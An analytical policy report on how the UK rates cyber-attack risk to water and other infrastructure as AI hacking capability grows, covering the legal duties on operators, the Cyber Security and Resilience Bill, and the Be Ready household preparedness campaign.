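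Large changes between editions are another reason to treat the impact scores cautiously. The general failure of water infrastructure moved from the bottom row of the chart, minor, in 2025 to the top row in 2026. On the register's example figures, that is the difference between at most eight deaths and more than 1,000. The UK Government deserves credit for correcting the score after further analysis, though it may also have changed the scenario. But if officials can change their assessment of a familiar hazard this much between editions, their first published score for a new kind of attack could easily be wrong by two levels.

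### What 5–25% means in a single year

The likelihood scores cover two years for attacks and five for everything else, so risks with the same score can have different yearly chances. We can compare them if we assume that the chance is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. If the chance of at least one event over *n* years is *p*, the chance in a single year is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

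For an attack with a 25% chance over two years, the chance of escaping is 75%. The square root of 0.75 is about 0.87, so the chance of an attack in any one year is about 13%. The same method gives these ranges:

| Period | Attack rated 5–25% over two years | Accident or natural hazard rated 5–25% over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5–13% | 1–5.6% |
| 2 years | 5–25% | 2–11% |
| 5 years | 12–51% | 5–25% |
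| 10 years | 23–76% | 10–44% |

In the 2025 edition, the UK government says that using one five-point scale allows "like-for-like comparison between risks". That is only partly true because, as the table shows, officials assess the likelihood of attacks over two years and of floods over five. If they assessed attacks over five years too, any attack with a two-year chance above about 11% would move into the top likelihood band, over 25%. Some attacks therefore look a full level less likely than an equally frequent flood.

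The yearly likelihood ranges for a cyber attack on water and a general water failure overlap between 2.5% and 5.6%, so an attack near the bottom of its range could be less likely than a failure near the top of its range.

The period a score covers also affects how worrying it seems. In BCI research, resilience professionals named cyber security, climate and AI as their biggest concerns for the next five to ten years, while only 3.4% named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern. The register puts a pandemic two impact levels above cyber attacks. The professionals may be neglecting pandemics, as the BCI suggests, but they are also looking further ahead than the register does. Over ten years, even the lowest likelihood in the register's band for cyber attacks amounts to nearly a one-in-four chance.

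### What Britain's record suggests about the likelihood

No attack on the scale of the register's water scenario has happened in Britain, but that is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the true chance were 25% every two years, the top of the register's band, there would still be a 24% chance of a decade without such an attack, compared with 77% if the true chance were 5%, the bottom of the band. A decade without an attack is therefore about three times as likely at the bottom of the band as at the top.

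The police record strengthens this evidence, because no attack has made most police forces stop using their core systems either. If the two risks were independent, the chance of a decade with neither event would be about 60% at the bottom of the band and 6% at the top. Past experience therefore supports the lower part of the band, since a decade with neither event is roughly ten times as likely at the bottom as at the top.

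This calculation assumes that the danger has stayed constant, but most of those ten years came before AI could carry out a long attack by itself and before the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. The record is a good reason to doubt that the chance was near 25% in the past, but it is much weaker evidence about the next two years.

### How the cyber scores have changed

The 2020 register is a poor baseline because officials adopted the structure and method of the classified assessment only in the 2023 edition. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the 2023 edition gave cyber attacks on infrastructure an impact score of 3 out of 5. The 2025 edition has the same impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. Its list of the main changes since 2023 does not include the cyber score, so the likelihood was presumably the same in 2023. The 2026 chart again shows a moderate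 impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

The published cyber score has not changed in three years, while AI models went from failing expert-level hacking puzzles to taking over a hardened simulated network. Officials did change other scores between 2023 and 2025, lowering the likelihood of a conventional attack on infrastructure from 4 to 3 and raising that of disruption to oil trade routes from 2 to 3.

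Officials may have judged that better defences cancelled out better attackers. But the score could also have stayed the same while the danger grew. Each likelihood band is wide, so a risk could quadruple from 6% to 24% and keep the same score. Averaging can also hide increases. If the three new attacks joined the eight in the 2025 edition, the group would contain eleven. If all eleven started with a likelihood score of 4 and officials rounded the average to the nearest whole number, six would have to rise to 5 before the point on the chart moved. The unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that AI has made no difference.

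### Whether a two-year judgement can keep up with AI

Even the two-year period that officials use for attacks may be too long for AI. The AI Security Institute found in May that the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every five months. At that pace, it would grow about 28-fold in two years. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR estimates a doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean about a hundredfold increase over two years. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the institute's figure is more relevant to hacking.

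Neither figure measures the chance of an attack. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need to do it. That doesn't depend on whether anyone wants to attack a British water company, how well the company would respond, or whether an intruder could use their access to cut off the water supply. AI could therefore improve enormously without attacks becoming proportionally more likely.

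Some invented growth rates show how much this matters. Take an attack that would have a 5% chance over two years if the danger stayed at its starting level:

- If the danger doubled every year, the two-year chance would be about 10%, and the score would stay the same.
- If it doubled every five months, in step with the institute's figure, the chance would be about 34%, and the score would rise to 5.

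The faster rate is almost certainly too high, since it assumes that intent and defences don't limit attackers at all. If the danger doubled once a year, the score would be right for an attack that started below about 12% and too low for one that started above that. So the 5–25% band can remain accurate despite a fair amount of progress in AI, mainly because it is so wide.

A careful official would also have allowed for some progress in AI, since the score is meant to cover the whole two years. The guide does not give the rate of improvement that officials assumed, so a water company cannot tell whether the newest models are more dangerous than the government expected.

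Delays before publication use up part of the two years. The 2023 register, published in August, rested on an assessment that the Cabinet Office had completed in 2022, at least seven months earlier. Officials now reassess risks continuously, and the Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, describes this approach as "robust and agile". It should work reasonably well for people who can see the classified assessment, but everyone else has to wait for a new public edition, and the last two came out about a year and a half apart. At the pace the institute reports, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow about twelvefold in that time.

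Less than five months after the July register came out, the institute announced that AI models had beaten its hardest test network. That result justifies reviewing the score, though it might not justify changing it, because the test had no human defenders and no water plant. Officials could publish a short note saying whether the score had changed, without waiting for the next edition.

### Planning around one scenario

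In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the government for relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. Officials had prepared for a pandemic resembling influenza and then faced a different disease. The Inquiry said they should assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

The government has accepted much of this. In the 2025 edition, officials committed to using "multiple and varied scenarios" when assessing impacts, and the Cabinet Office says its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The Cabinet Office had already commissioned a review of the method from the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2021, and its findings fed into the 2023 changes, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023).

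The same change is harder to see in the cyber entries. Flooding has three scenarios on the 2026 chart, while cyber attacks have one averaged point. In the published water scenario, an attacker destroys one company's control systems, which everybody would notice. A company that prepared only for that might miss an intruder who quietly altered the chemical dosing. It would also be unprepared for a fault in software that several companies share. The classified assessment may well include such variations, but a supplier or small charity that relies on the public register would not know about them.

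### Emergencies that happen together

A House of Lords committee argued in December 2021 that the government looked at risks too much in isolation, although one emergency can cause another or happen during it. The government's main reply is that it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. Some entries also include knock-on effects. In the scenario for a national power failure, for example, water, sewage, fuel and communications quickly fail as well. In the 2026 guide, officials advise infrastructure companies to check whether their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time.

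This is sensible advice, but the register still scores each scenario separately. Even its eight "linked scenarios" are mostly versions of a single risk and do not combine emergencies. A planner is more likely to face at least one severe attack than to face any particular one. If the water, police and data centre attacks each have a 5–25% chance over two years and are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14–58%.

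Attacks on different sectors probably aren't independent. A hostile state might save its access to several sectors and use all of it in the same week, and an AI tool that worked against one target could soon be tried on others. If the individual scores stayed the same, strong links between attacks would make it less likely that the country faced any attack in a given two years, but more likely that it faced several together. Mutual aid and police cover for other services would then be least available when people most needed them. A chart that plots each emergency separately cannot show this, so the government would need at least one scenario that combines attacks.

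### How far outsiders can check the scores

The Lords committee also thought the government kept too much of its risk assessment secret. Ministers have since become somewhat more open, starting with the 2023 register. There are good reasons to keep some details of cyber risks secret. For example, an explanation of exactly why one water company was vulnerable would be very useful to an attacker.

Instead of publishing everything, the government relies on panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office. Officials also give every score a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it. These checks should catch careless estimates, but they are less helpful to outsiders who want to know whether, and how much, the experts disagreed about AI. Infosecurity Magazine gives a wide range of scores for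 a digital breakdown but only single bands for the three attacks, even though attacks are harder to predict.

Officials could reveal more without helping attackers. They could publish separate impact scores for water, police and data centres, with the range of uncertainty around each, and state roughly how much AI progress they had assumed. They could also count how many of the scenarios they rated at 5–25% in past editions happened within the period assessed. If the estimates were sound, about 5–25% of them should have. The count would include floods, strikes and disease outbreaks as well as attacks, so it wouldn't expose any company's defences.

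## Whether the duties on operators are enough

Officials and emergency services use the National Risk Register to decide what to plan for, but listing a risk in it does not oblige anyone to act. A water company's obligation to keep attackers out, or to report a break-in, comes from other laws. Those laws are fairly demanding for large water suppliers and weaker for police forces, and they barely cover data centres. A bill near the end of its passage through Parliament would cover data centres but not the police.

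### What the law requires now

The main cyber security law, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, covers essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It applies to water companies that supply at least 200,000 people. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the systems their service depends on, and must tell their regulator within 72 hours about any incident that significantly disrupts the supply. The maximum fine is £17 million.

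In England, the Drinking Water Inspectorate assesses water companies against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The framework describes results, such as monitoring systems well enough to notice an intruder, and lets each company decide how to achieve them. So if an old controller no longer gets updates, an engineer can protect it by disconnecting it. But companies and inspectors can also disagree about how much protection is proportionate.

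The Regulations do not cover sewage, although the register's water scenario does. They also concentrate on the systems that keep drinking water flowing, whereas the intruder at South Staffordshire Water got in through office IT. That company was easily large enough for the Regulations to apply, but this legal duty did not give it good security. Nobody there noticed the attacker for 20 months, and the company was eventually fined under data protection law.

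Police forces have no equivalent duty. Data protection law requires them to keep personal information secure, and the regulator, the ICO, can fine them. But it usually reduces fines for public bodies, because the money would come out of public services. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its whole workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the reduction. The police inspectorate can publicly criticise a force's technology but cannot order the force to replace it.

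The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gave operators more government support in a crisis but no new legal duties.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 deals with emergencies of every kind and divides organisations into two groups. Category 1 responders, including the police, fire services, councils and NHS bodies, must assess risks, write plans and warn the public. Category 2 responders, including water, energy and transport companies, must cooperate with them and share information. Under this Act, a police force has to plan for a long water outage, while the water company only has to help. (A separate government direction requires water companies to plan for emergencies, including by supplying at least 10 litres per person per day when the taps fail.)

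If an organisation ignores the Act, a minister or another responder can take it to the High Court, but the Act sets no fines and creates no inspectorate.

| | Large water company | Police force | Commercial data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cyber security duty now | 2018 Regulations | Data protection law | No dedicated law |
| Who checks | Drinking Water Inspectorate | Police inspectorate and ICO | No dedicated regulator |
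| Role under the 2004 Act | Category 2 | Category 1 | None |
| Effect of the new Bill | Wider, faster reporting and higher fines | None on the force itself | New duties, with Ofcom as regulator |

### Whom the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill adds

The Bill amends the 2018 Regulations. As the government introduced it in November 2025, it adds:

- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if only their owner uses them
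- medium-sized and large managed service providers, the companies that run other organisations' IT
- companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use, for example by managing car chargers
- suppliers that a regulator designates as critical because their failure could seriously disrupt an essential service

Parliament's most direct answer to the problem of shared suppliers is to let regulators designate a supplier and set it security duties of its own. A regulator could do this, for example, if several water companies relied on one firm to maintain their controllers.

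The Bill does not cover police forces or most of the public sector, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). A company that runs a force's computers would usually count as a managed service provider, so the police would benefit indirectly. But the Bill would probably not have covered Eurofins, which ran a forensic laboratory, or Digital ID, which made identity cards, because neither's business is running other people's IT. Their breaches were among those that most disrupted or exposed the police. A regulator could not easily designate them as critical suppliers either, because the police are not an essential service under the Regulations.

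### What operators would have to report

An operator would have to send a short first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The notices would go to the NCSC as well as the regulator. Operators would also have to report significant incidents that have not yet disrupted a service, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains.

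The 24-hour reporting duty closes the gap that let water companies avoid reporting an intruder who got in and waited. If the NCSC heard about such an intruder at one company, it could warn the others to look for the same signs. But the 24 hours start only when somebody notices the intruder. At South Staffordshire Water, they would have started in July 2022, almost two years after the attacker got in.

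Even a prompt notice may come too late to help the first victim. In the AI Security Institute's hardest test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the network in about 15 hours. An AI agent working at that speed could finish its attack before the first notice was due, so fast reporting mainly protects the organisations the agent might attack next.

Data centres and managed service providers would also have to notify customers probably harmed by an incident. Business Quarter says this notice would come after the full report, so a hospital that keeps its records in an affected data centre might have no legal right to hear from the operator for three days. A sensible hospital would insist on a contract that requires earlier warning.

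The Bill as introduced sets a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for more serious failures, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. The 4% limit exceeds £17 million once a company's turnover passes £425 million. A company with a turnover of £2 billion would face a maximum of £80 million, nearly five times the present limit. Ignoring a government direction on national security could bring a fine of up to 10% of turnover.

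### Why the new duties will arrive late

The Bill is not yet law. It was at report stage in the Commons in May 2026, according to POST. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that it had reached the Lords by 17 June. In October peers defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December.

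The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has kept changing. In August the government floated a ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*. Peers also debated making executives personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment intended to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the details will follow in later regulations, after consultation with industry. Those regulations could help fill the gap in what AI companies must report about their own agents, depending on whom they cover.

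*UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that nobody expects enforcement before 2028. Officials had finished the core provisions in 2022. The register's July 2026 scores cover attacks over two years, so most of that period will have passed before a regulator can fine anyone under the new rules. Criminals could have tools like GPT-6.2 Astra well before then.

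Companies can prepare before then, and the better ones probably will, but those that most need a regulator to push them have the least reason to start early.

### What else the government has done and promised

In July 2026, alongside the new register, the Cabinet Office published a progress report on the government's 2025 Resilience Action Plan, which includes several measures relevant to cyber attacks. Officials have assessed how ready local resilience forums are for a cyber attack and for a loss of water. A separate internal review covered 23 national response capabilities and included a team whose job was to challenge the findings. The Cabinet Office also planned to pilot an index of cyber resilience across critical national infrastructure in 2026. These are sensible steps, but the progress report gives no results from them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a typical forum would cope.

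The Government Cyber Action Plan, published in January 2026, covers the government's own systems. A separate National Cyber Action Plan is meant to protect the wider economy, but as of 5 December it has not appeared. Ministers first promised it by the end of 2025, postponed it in July when Keir Starmer resigned, and then missed a mid-November target. They now plan to publish it on 9 December.

The Cabinet Office's press release *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (3 December 2026) says the government will ban the public sector and providers of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms, and will require medium-sized and large businesses to report ransomware attacks. Both measures need a National Security Bill that ministers have yet to bring forward.

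A ban on ransom payments should make these organisations less attractive to criminals, but it will do little to deter a hostile state that wants disruption rather than money. A water company that could not legally pay a ransom to regain access to its systems would have to rebuild them, so the ban makes good backups and a tested recovery plan more important.

### The review of the 2004 Act, mayors and the 2027 exercise

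The government must review the Civil Contingencies Act every five years. The last review, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022*, recommended amending the Act. According to Field's *A strong foundation for national resilience*, the review found that the Act had met its objective, and that there was little appetite for a fundamental overhaul but a case for targeted changes. The next review is due in March 2027, and its public call for views closed on 5 October (Crick, *Whole-of-society resilience*, 2026).

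The review will also help decide what mayors do in an emergency. The government wants to give mayors and their regional authorities a formal role in preparation and recovery, and is considering whether to make them responders under the Act. A mayor can publicly press a slow council or company, which a committee of officials cannot easily do. But water companies' areas do not follow mayoral boundaries, so a single attack could involve several mayors as well as the existing forums. The forums follow police boundaries, which may change because the government wants fewer forces. Unless the new law makes clear who leads, involving mayors could slow decisions.

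Officials are rewriting the "War Books", which set out what each department would do in a conflict. In 2027 the government will also hold a national home defence exercise, with participants from local responders up to ministers. The Cabinet Office expects hundreds of officials to take part but does not mention water companies or data centre operators. Without them, the exercise could test how ministers respond to a report that water pumps have stopped, but not how quickly anyone could restart them.

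### The case for firmer duties

The National Police Chiefs' Council told Parliament in April 2026 that the 2004 Act left gaps in enforcement and produced inconsistent results between regions. It wants the law to require private companies in sectors such as energy, transport and telecoms to keep up-to-date resilience plans. It also wants the law to guarantee regular testing and funding. The chiefs have an obvious interest, since their officers get the extra work when another service fails. They complain that police end up "absorbing the risks created by gaps in other areas".

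Their examples weaken the argument a little, because energy, transport and telecoms companies already have legal duties on cyber security. A general duty to plan would be most useful where an attack is only one possible cause of disruption. A company might meet every rule on passwords and monitoring and still not know how to run its sites by hand for a fortnight. Testing would help more than another written plan, because staff can find out during an exercise that the manual valves have seized or that only two people know how to use them.

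Others want the law to cover more organisations. Martin reported that in November the Lords National Resilience Committee called the Bill's scope "limited" and asked ministers to widen it and to give regulators enough staff to enforce the law. One of its members, Lindsay Northover, pointed out in July that the Bill would not cover Jaguar Land Rover or Marks & Spencer, both victims of damaging attacks in 2025. European Union rules extend to manufacturing, food production and public administration.

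### The government's case for advice

Angela Eagle, then the security minister, told the National Resilience Committee on 16 July that the part of the 2004 Act that sets out local responders' duties "is solid and works well". Roger Hargreaves, the official responsible for the review, expected it to cover regulations and guidance as much as the Act itself. He opposed turning local resilience forums into separate legal bodies because their members might then pass their own responsibilities to the new organisation. That is a real danger because the forums don't own the equipment, such as pumps and patrol cars, needed to carry out those responsibilities.

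Hargreaves described a cyber security model "built largely on advice rather than mandation". Businesses that adopt a few basic protections are much less likely to make an insurance claim for a cyber incident and may pay lower premiums, so they have good reason to act without a law. The insurance evidence probably exaggerates the benefit, because businesses that volunteer for a security certificate are likely to be more careful in other ways too. Hargreaves was more persuasive in arguing that the government could hardly fix the security of a million small firms one by one. Without enforcement, a legal duty on those firms would mostly produce paperwork.

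But this argument is about ordinary businesses. Eagle and Hargreaves both accepted that CNI needs regulation, and Hargreaves said officials were looking for parts of it that no regulator covers. He also gave the best reason for firmer duties, which is that a company can make a decision that is sensible for itself but causes an emergency for other people. A water company that puts off replacing its controllers saves the full cost, while its customers, the hospitals and the police bear much of the damage if an attack succeeds. Advice cannot correct that, because the company may already understand the risk.

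For large water companies, the disagreement is therefore mostly about testing and enforcement. The case for new duties is stronger for the police. Forces hold sensitive data and other services depend on them, but they have no cyber security regulator that can require improvements and no customers who can leave. Excluding them from the Bill is hard to justify on the government's own reasoning about CNI.

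### Who pays, and what it means for water bills

After taxpayers had to support a company hit by an attack, a peer asked who should pay. Neither Eagle nor Hargreaves answered directly, and Hargreaves called it a policy question. In practice, ministers expect businesses to pay for their own protection, with some government help, including £90 million for small and medium-sized firms. The Bill would also let regulators recover their costs from the companies they oversee.

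Water companies in England and Wales largely pass their costs on to customers. Every five years the economic regulator, Ofwat, decides how much each company may spend and collect through bills. For 2025 to 2030 it allowed £104 billion across the industry and an average bill increase of 36% before inflation, mostly for reasons unrelated to cyber security. Companies recover some spending immediately and the rest over many years, with a return for investors.

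Suppose a company with a million customers spends £60 million on new controllers and recovers the money evenly over 15 years, with a 4% return on the outstanding balance. Each customer would pay £6.40 in the first year, falling to about £4.20 in the last, or £79 in total before inflation. Most people could afford that, but a poor family pays about the same as a rich one and cannot switch supplier. Customers could also pay twice if an earlier settlement funded work that the company never did. Ofwat can make companies return money for some undelivered improvements, and cyber security work needs the same checks even if the details have to stay secret.

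Shareholders should bear fines, and they usually pay part of the cost when a company spends more than Ofwat allowed. This gives managers a reason to wait for the next settlement before starting expensive work. The current settlement runs until 2030, well after the NCSC expects an AI-powered attack on infrastructure. If the government wants faster replacement, it may have to let companies recover approved security spending sooner.

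The police cannot recover the cost of a new duty through customer bills. Their money comes mainly from government grants and council tax, so a duty without new funding would compete with patrols and investigations for money. For this reason, the police chiefs asked for duties and funding together. They also admit that resilience has a low profile inside forces and loses out to daily pressures, which suggests that the funding would need to be reserved for resilience.

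### Tests that could settle the argument

Recovery times would be the most useful evidence. An inspector could choose a treatment works, ask the company to run it by hand for three days, and then time engineers as they rebuild a spare controller from backups. Repeating this at several companies would show whether the present duties ensure that operators can recover. The government could reasonably resist new obligations if most companies rebuilt the controller within hours and had enough staff to run the works by hand. If companies that had passed their inspections failed the exercise, the police chiefs would have a strong case for compulsory testing.

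Police forces could run a similar test by disconnecting a region from its core systems for a shift while keeping them on standby. The forces could measure how much longer officers took to reach urgent calls and how often officers missed a warning about a violent suspect.

Ed de Minckwitz, a former government adviser, told the National Resilience Committee that departments should not "mark their own homework". The Cabinet Office has promised independent panels to examine its plans for the most serious crises, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. The panels would be more convincing if they published a version of their findings. The timing of reports on national exercises also matters. The Cabinet Office aims to publish its report on Pegasus, the 2025 pandemic exercise, in winter 2026, roughly a year after the exercise took place. A similar wait after the 2027 exercise would delay its lessons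 until 2028, too late for the review of the 2004 Act.

The number of reported incidents will be a poor test of the duties, because reports should rise once the Bill takes effect and operators have to disclose intrusions that they can now keep to themselves. A better measure would be how long companies take to discover an intruder. If that time fell from months to days at regulated companies but stayed the same at similar organisations that received only advice, it would be good evidence that the duties were working.

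## The Be Ready campaign and whether household preparation helps

Regulators are unlikely to enforce the new duties on operators before 2028. In the meantime, the government has asked households to keep enough supplies at home to manage for three days. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, launched the campaign, called Be Ready, on 22 October 2026. The request is meant for those who can afford it, and Jarvis said that "those who can follow this advice should follow this advice."

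### What the campaign asks people to do

Be Ready is a three-year campaign, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). Much of the advice predates the campaign, as the government has published guidance for households since May 2024 on its Prepare website, which officials have now updated and renamed Be Ready. More than 500 charities, businesses and other organisations have agreed to pass on the campaign's messages. Radio and social media advertising will target older people and families with young children.

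The launch statement includes no budget or plans for schools. Peers on the National Resilience Committee want resilience taught from primary school onwards, according to the London Emergencies Trust's *Lords report warns the UK is underprepared* (2026).

The *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) covers water, food, light, warmth, medicine, money and communication. A longer web version, *Be ready for emergencies*, gives reasons for many of the items. For example, people should keep some cash in case card payments and cash machines fail, and parents should choose ready-made baby formula because they may not be able to boil water. Some steps are free, such as joining the Priority Services Register, which energy and water companies use to find customers who need extra help in an outage. Households with a child under five are eligible.

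Cyber attacks are a small part of the campaign. Its home page, *Be Ready*, begins "From severe weather to cyber attacks", but the launch statement gives only storms and wildfires as examples and does not mention cyber attacks, hostile states or AI. Before the launch, the minister Louise Sandher-Jones had said the campaign would also tell households more about threats from hostile states, according to the UK Defence Journal.

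The omission does not change how much water a family needs, but it may affect which other items people bother to get. Somebody thinking about storms will probably buy a torch, but may not see why they need cash or a paper list of phone numbers.

### Three days for a household of four

At three litres per person per day, four people need 36 litres of drinking water for three days, which is eighteen two-litre bottles weighing 36 kilograms. They also need three days of food that needs no cooking.

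The checklist has no prices, so the costs below are rough assumptions, including 40p a litre for water and £4 per person per day for food. The last column comes from the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026*, a survey of 10,791 adults.

| Item | Amount for four people | Assumed cost | Adults who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottled drinking water | 36 litres | £14 | 4% |
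| Food that needs no cooking | 3 days each | £48 | 60% |
| Torch and spare batteries | 1 | £10 | 53% (torch) |
| Battery or wind-up FM radio | 1 | £20 | 23% |
| Power bank for phones | 1 | £15 | 54% |
| First aid supplies | 1 set | £10 | 63% |
| Hand sanitiser and wipes | 1 pack of each | £5 | 71% (sanitiser) |

A family starting with no supplies would spend about £120, not counting medicines, blankets and emergency cash. A family that lacked only the water and the radio, the two items households are least likely to have, would spend about £34. If the family eats the food before it expires and replaces it, buying the food is mostly spending money earlier, not spending more.

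The 36 litres are only for drinking. When the Prepare website opened in 2024, it also recommended a more comfortable 10 litres per person per day, to allow for basic cooking and hygiene, the Financial Times reported. That would be 120 litres for the same family. The new checklist gives only the lower figure and notes that other tasks need more. This simplification is probably sensible, since people are more likely to find room for 18 bottles than for 60. But a family that stored only 36 litres would have no extra water for flushing the toilet unless it was among the 25% with a water butt.

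Without power, the family would eat cold food, rely on blankets for warmth and ration phone use. One power bank will not keep four phones charged for three days, so it would make sense to leave one phone on and use the radio for news.

### Why the government wants households to prepare

Ministers argue that if most people can look after themselves for a few days, emergency services can concentrate on those who can't. Suppose an attack leaves 100,000 people without piped water, and they need 300,000 litres of drinking water a day. If 4% of them have a three-day supply, crews have to deliver the other 288,000 litres a day. If 40% have one, deliveries fall to 180,000 litres, and crews can reach care homes sooner.

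Storing water at home eases demand for emergency supplies only if the people who have done it don't collect free water as well. Somebody with 18 bottles in the garage may still do so, especially if nobody can say when the taps will come back on. Clear information about the outage could therefore matter as much as the stored water.

The authorities also have to know who needs help, and their lists can be badly incomplete. In July Angela Eagle, Jarvis's predecessor, told the National Resilience Committee that during the Covid pandemic central government expected 8,000 or 9,000 people in the Wirral to need to shield at home because of their health. The real number was at least three times that, and local volunteers found many of the people the official data had missed. The Priority Services Register could have the same weakness, because it depends on people signing up.

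The Cabinet Office also points out that France, Ireland and the Netherlands use the same three-day standard. This suggests that three days is a reasonable request, but it doesn't show that people in those countries meet the standard.

### What people had at home before the launch

The government ran its first survey of public preparedness in spring 2025 and published the results in the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025*. The second ran from February to May 2026, before the new National Risk Register and Be Ready, so it is a baseline for the campaign and cannot show whether the campaign has worked.

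| Share of adults | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Felt their household was largely or totally prepared | 13% | 13% |
| Thought they could last a day or less without power, gas and water | 32% | 25% |
| Had three days of food that needs no cooking | 66% | 60% |
| Thought a cyber attack on critical infrastructure was likely to affect their area within two years | 39% | 42% |
| Thought war was likely to affect their area within two years | 19% | 28% |
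| Did not have enough money to prepare further | 27% | 29% |

People became more confident that they could cope, although fewer had suitable food. The answers about water are a stronger reason to doubt that confidence. When asked whether they had enough bottled water for three days, defined as at least nine litres per person, 37% of respondents said yes. When asked how many litres they had, only 4% reported enough, and 82% reported less than a day's supply. Other drinks would help, and 40% said they had three days' worth, but they may have overestimated these just as much.

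The public already takes cyber attacks seriously. In the survey, 42% of people expected an attack on services such as energy, health or transport to affect their area, the same share as expected dangerously hot weather. The survey covered attacks of any severity, so this result is consistent with the register's likelihood of 5–25%, which is for a severe attack only.

But worry does not reliably lead to preparation. *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready*, a University of Leeds briefing note, makes this point about people who have lived through a disaster. In *Action stations*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, Driscoll (2026) describes buying batteries, candles and a camping light when Russia put its nuclear forces on alert in 2022, then losing interest before getting to the water and tinned food.

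### Whether advice changes what people do

The share of adults who remembered seeing advice on preparing for emergencies rose from 19% in the 2025 survey to 23% in the 2026 survey. But among those who could recall where they had seen it, the share who acted on it fell from 63% to 56%. Multiplying the two figures for each year suggests that the share of all adults who saw advice and acted on it hardly changed, from roughly 12% to 13%.

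People who visited the Prepare website were more responsive, and 74% of them said they had acted on what they read. That figure probably overstates the website's effect, because people who look up emergency advice are already interested. "Acted" could also mean something as small as buying one torch.

British commentators tend to mention Sweden, whose government issued a guide called *In case of crisis or war* to the public in 2024. Driscoll, who asked European friends about such guides, reports that Swedes have read theirs and that storing food is not uncommon there. This is encouraging but anecdotal, and it doesn't separate the guide's effect from habits Swedes may already have had.

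A convincing evaluation would measure how many litres of water households store. Researchers could ask them before and after a campaign, and compare people who had seen it with similar people who had not. Britain is well placed to do this because the 2026 survey was the first to record litres in a usable form. The Cabinet Office could also run its radio advertising in some regions a few months before others. If water stocks rose equally in both groups of regions during those months, the advertising would probably not be the cause.

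In a poll for Verian's *National Resilience* (2026), 63% of people said they would trust the emergency services for information about responding to an emergency, compared with about a third for the UK government. Firefighters may therefore persuade people more easily than ministers can.

### A quiet launch and the case for a leaflet

The day after the launch, PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over "Lacklustre" National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reported that some people found the campaign too timid. The Conservatives had already proposed sending a printed pamphlet to every home, which would be more visible. One supporter, quoted in PoliticsHome's *Tories draw up plans for household emergency planning pamplet*, thought that posting something through people's doors would change how they saw their own role.

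There is a good practical argument for printed leaflets, because only 14% of adults had visited the Prepare website by spring 2026 and nobody can download a checklist once the power and the internet have gone. Printing and delivering leaflets to roughly 29 million households would not be very expensive either, at about £14 million assuming 50p each.

In July 2004 the Home Office began sending every household a 22-page booklet on disasters, accidents and terrorism, as iiab.live's *Preparing for Emergencies* describes. Two decades later, hardly anyone keeps three days of water. This suggests that a single mailing won't create a lasting habit, though after so long it doesn't show that the booklet failed at the time. A new leaflet would probably work best as part of the three-year campaign, with reminders to check supplies.

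### Households that cannot afford to stockpile

Lack of money was the most common obstacle in the 2026 survey, mentioned by 29%, while 23% did not know enough about what to do and 18% had nowhere to store supplies. A campaign can fix the lack of knowledge, but it can do much less for families with no money to spare.

Officials anticipated the difficulty for poorer households and developed Be Ready with charities that work with people who use food banks or have insecure housing. The checklist suggests buying an extra item or two during regular shopping trips and donating any spare supplies. These suggestions are considerate, but poorer households must still rely on their own tight budgets or other people's donations.

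The Leeds briefing note found that people who reported poor health were also less likely to have most types of supplies, so those who would suffer most without water are often the least prepared. This supports the government's argument that everyone else should prepare, to free up help for them. But the campaign could leave them further behind if that help didn't arrive. Giving water and a radio to people on low incomes who join the Priority Services Register would be a more direct remedy. At the prices assumed above, this would cost about £34 for a family of four.

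### Whether the advice alarms people

Governments have long worried about alarming people with emergency advice. Before 2004 the Home Office thought it alarmist to give such advice without evidence of a specific threat, according to spiked's *They warn too much* (2004). Eagle told peers in July 2026 that ministers did not want to frighten people. An official promised that the campaign would be nothing like "duck and cover", America's Cold War advice on nuclear attack (Financial Times, quoted in Midlane's *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food*, 2026).

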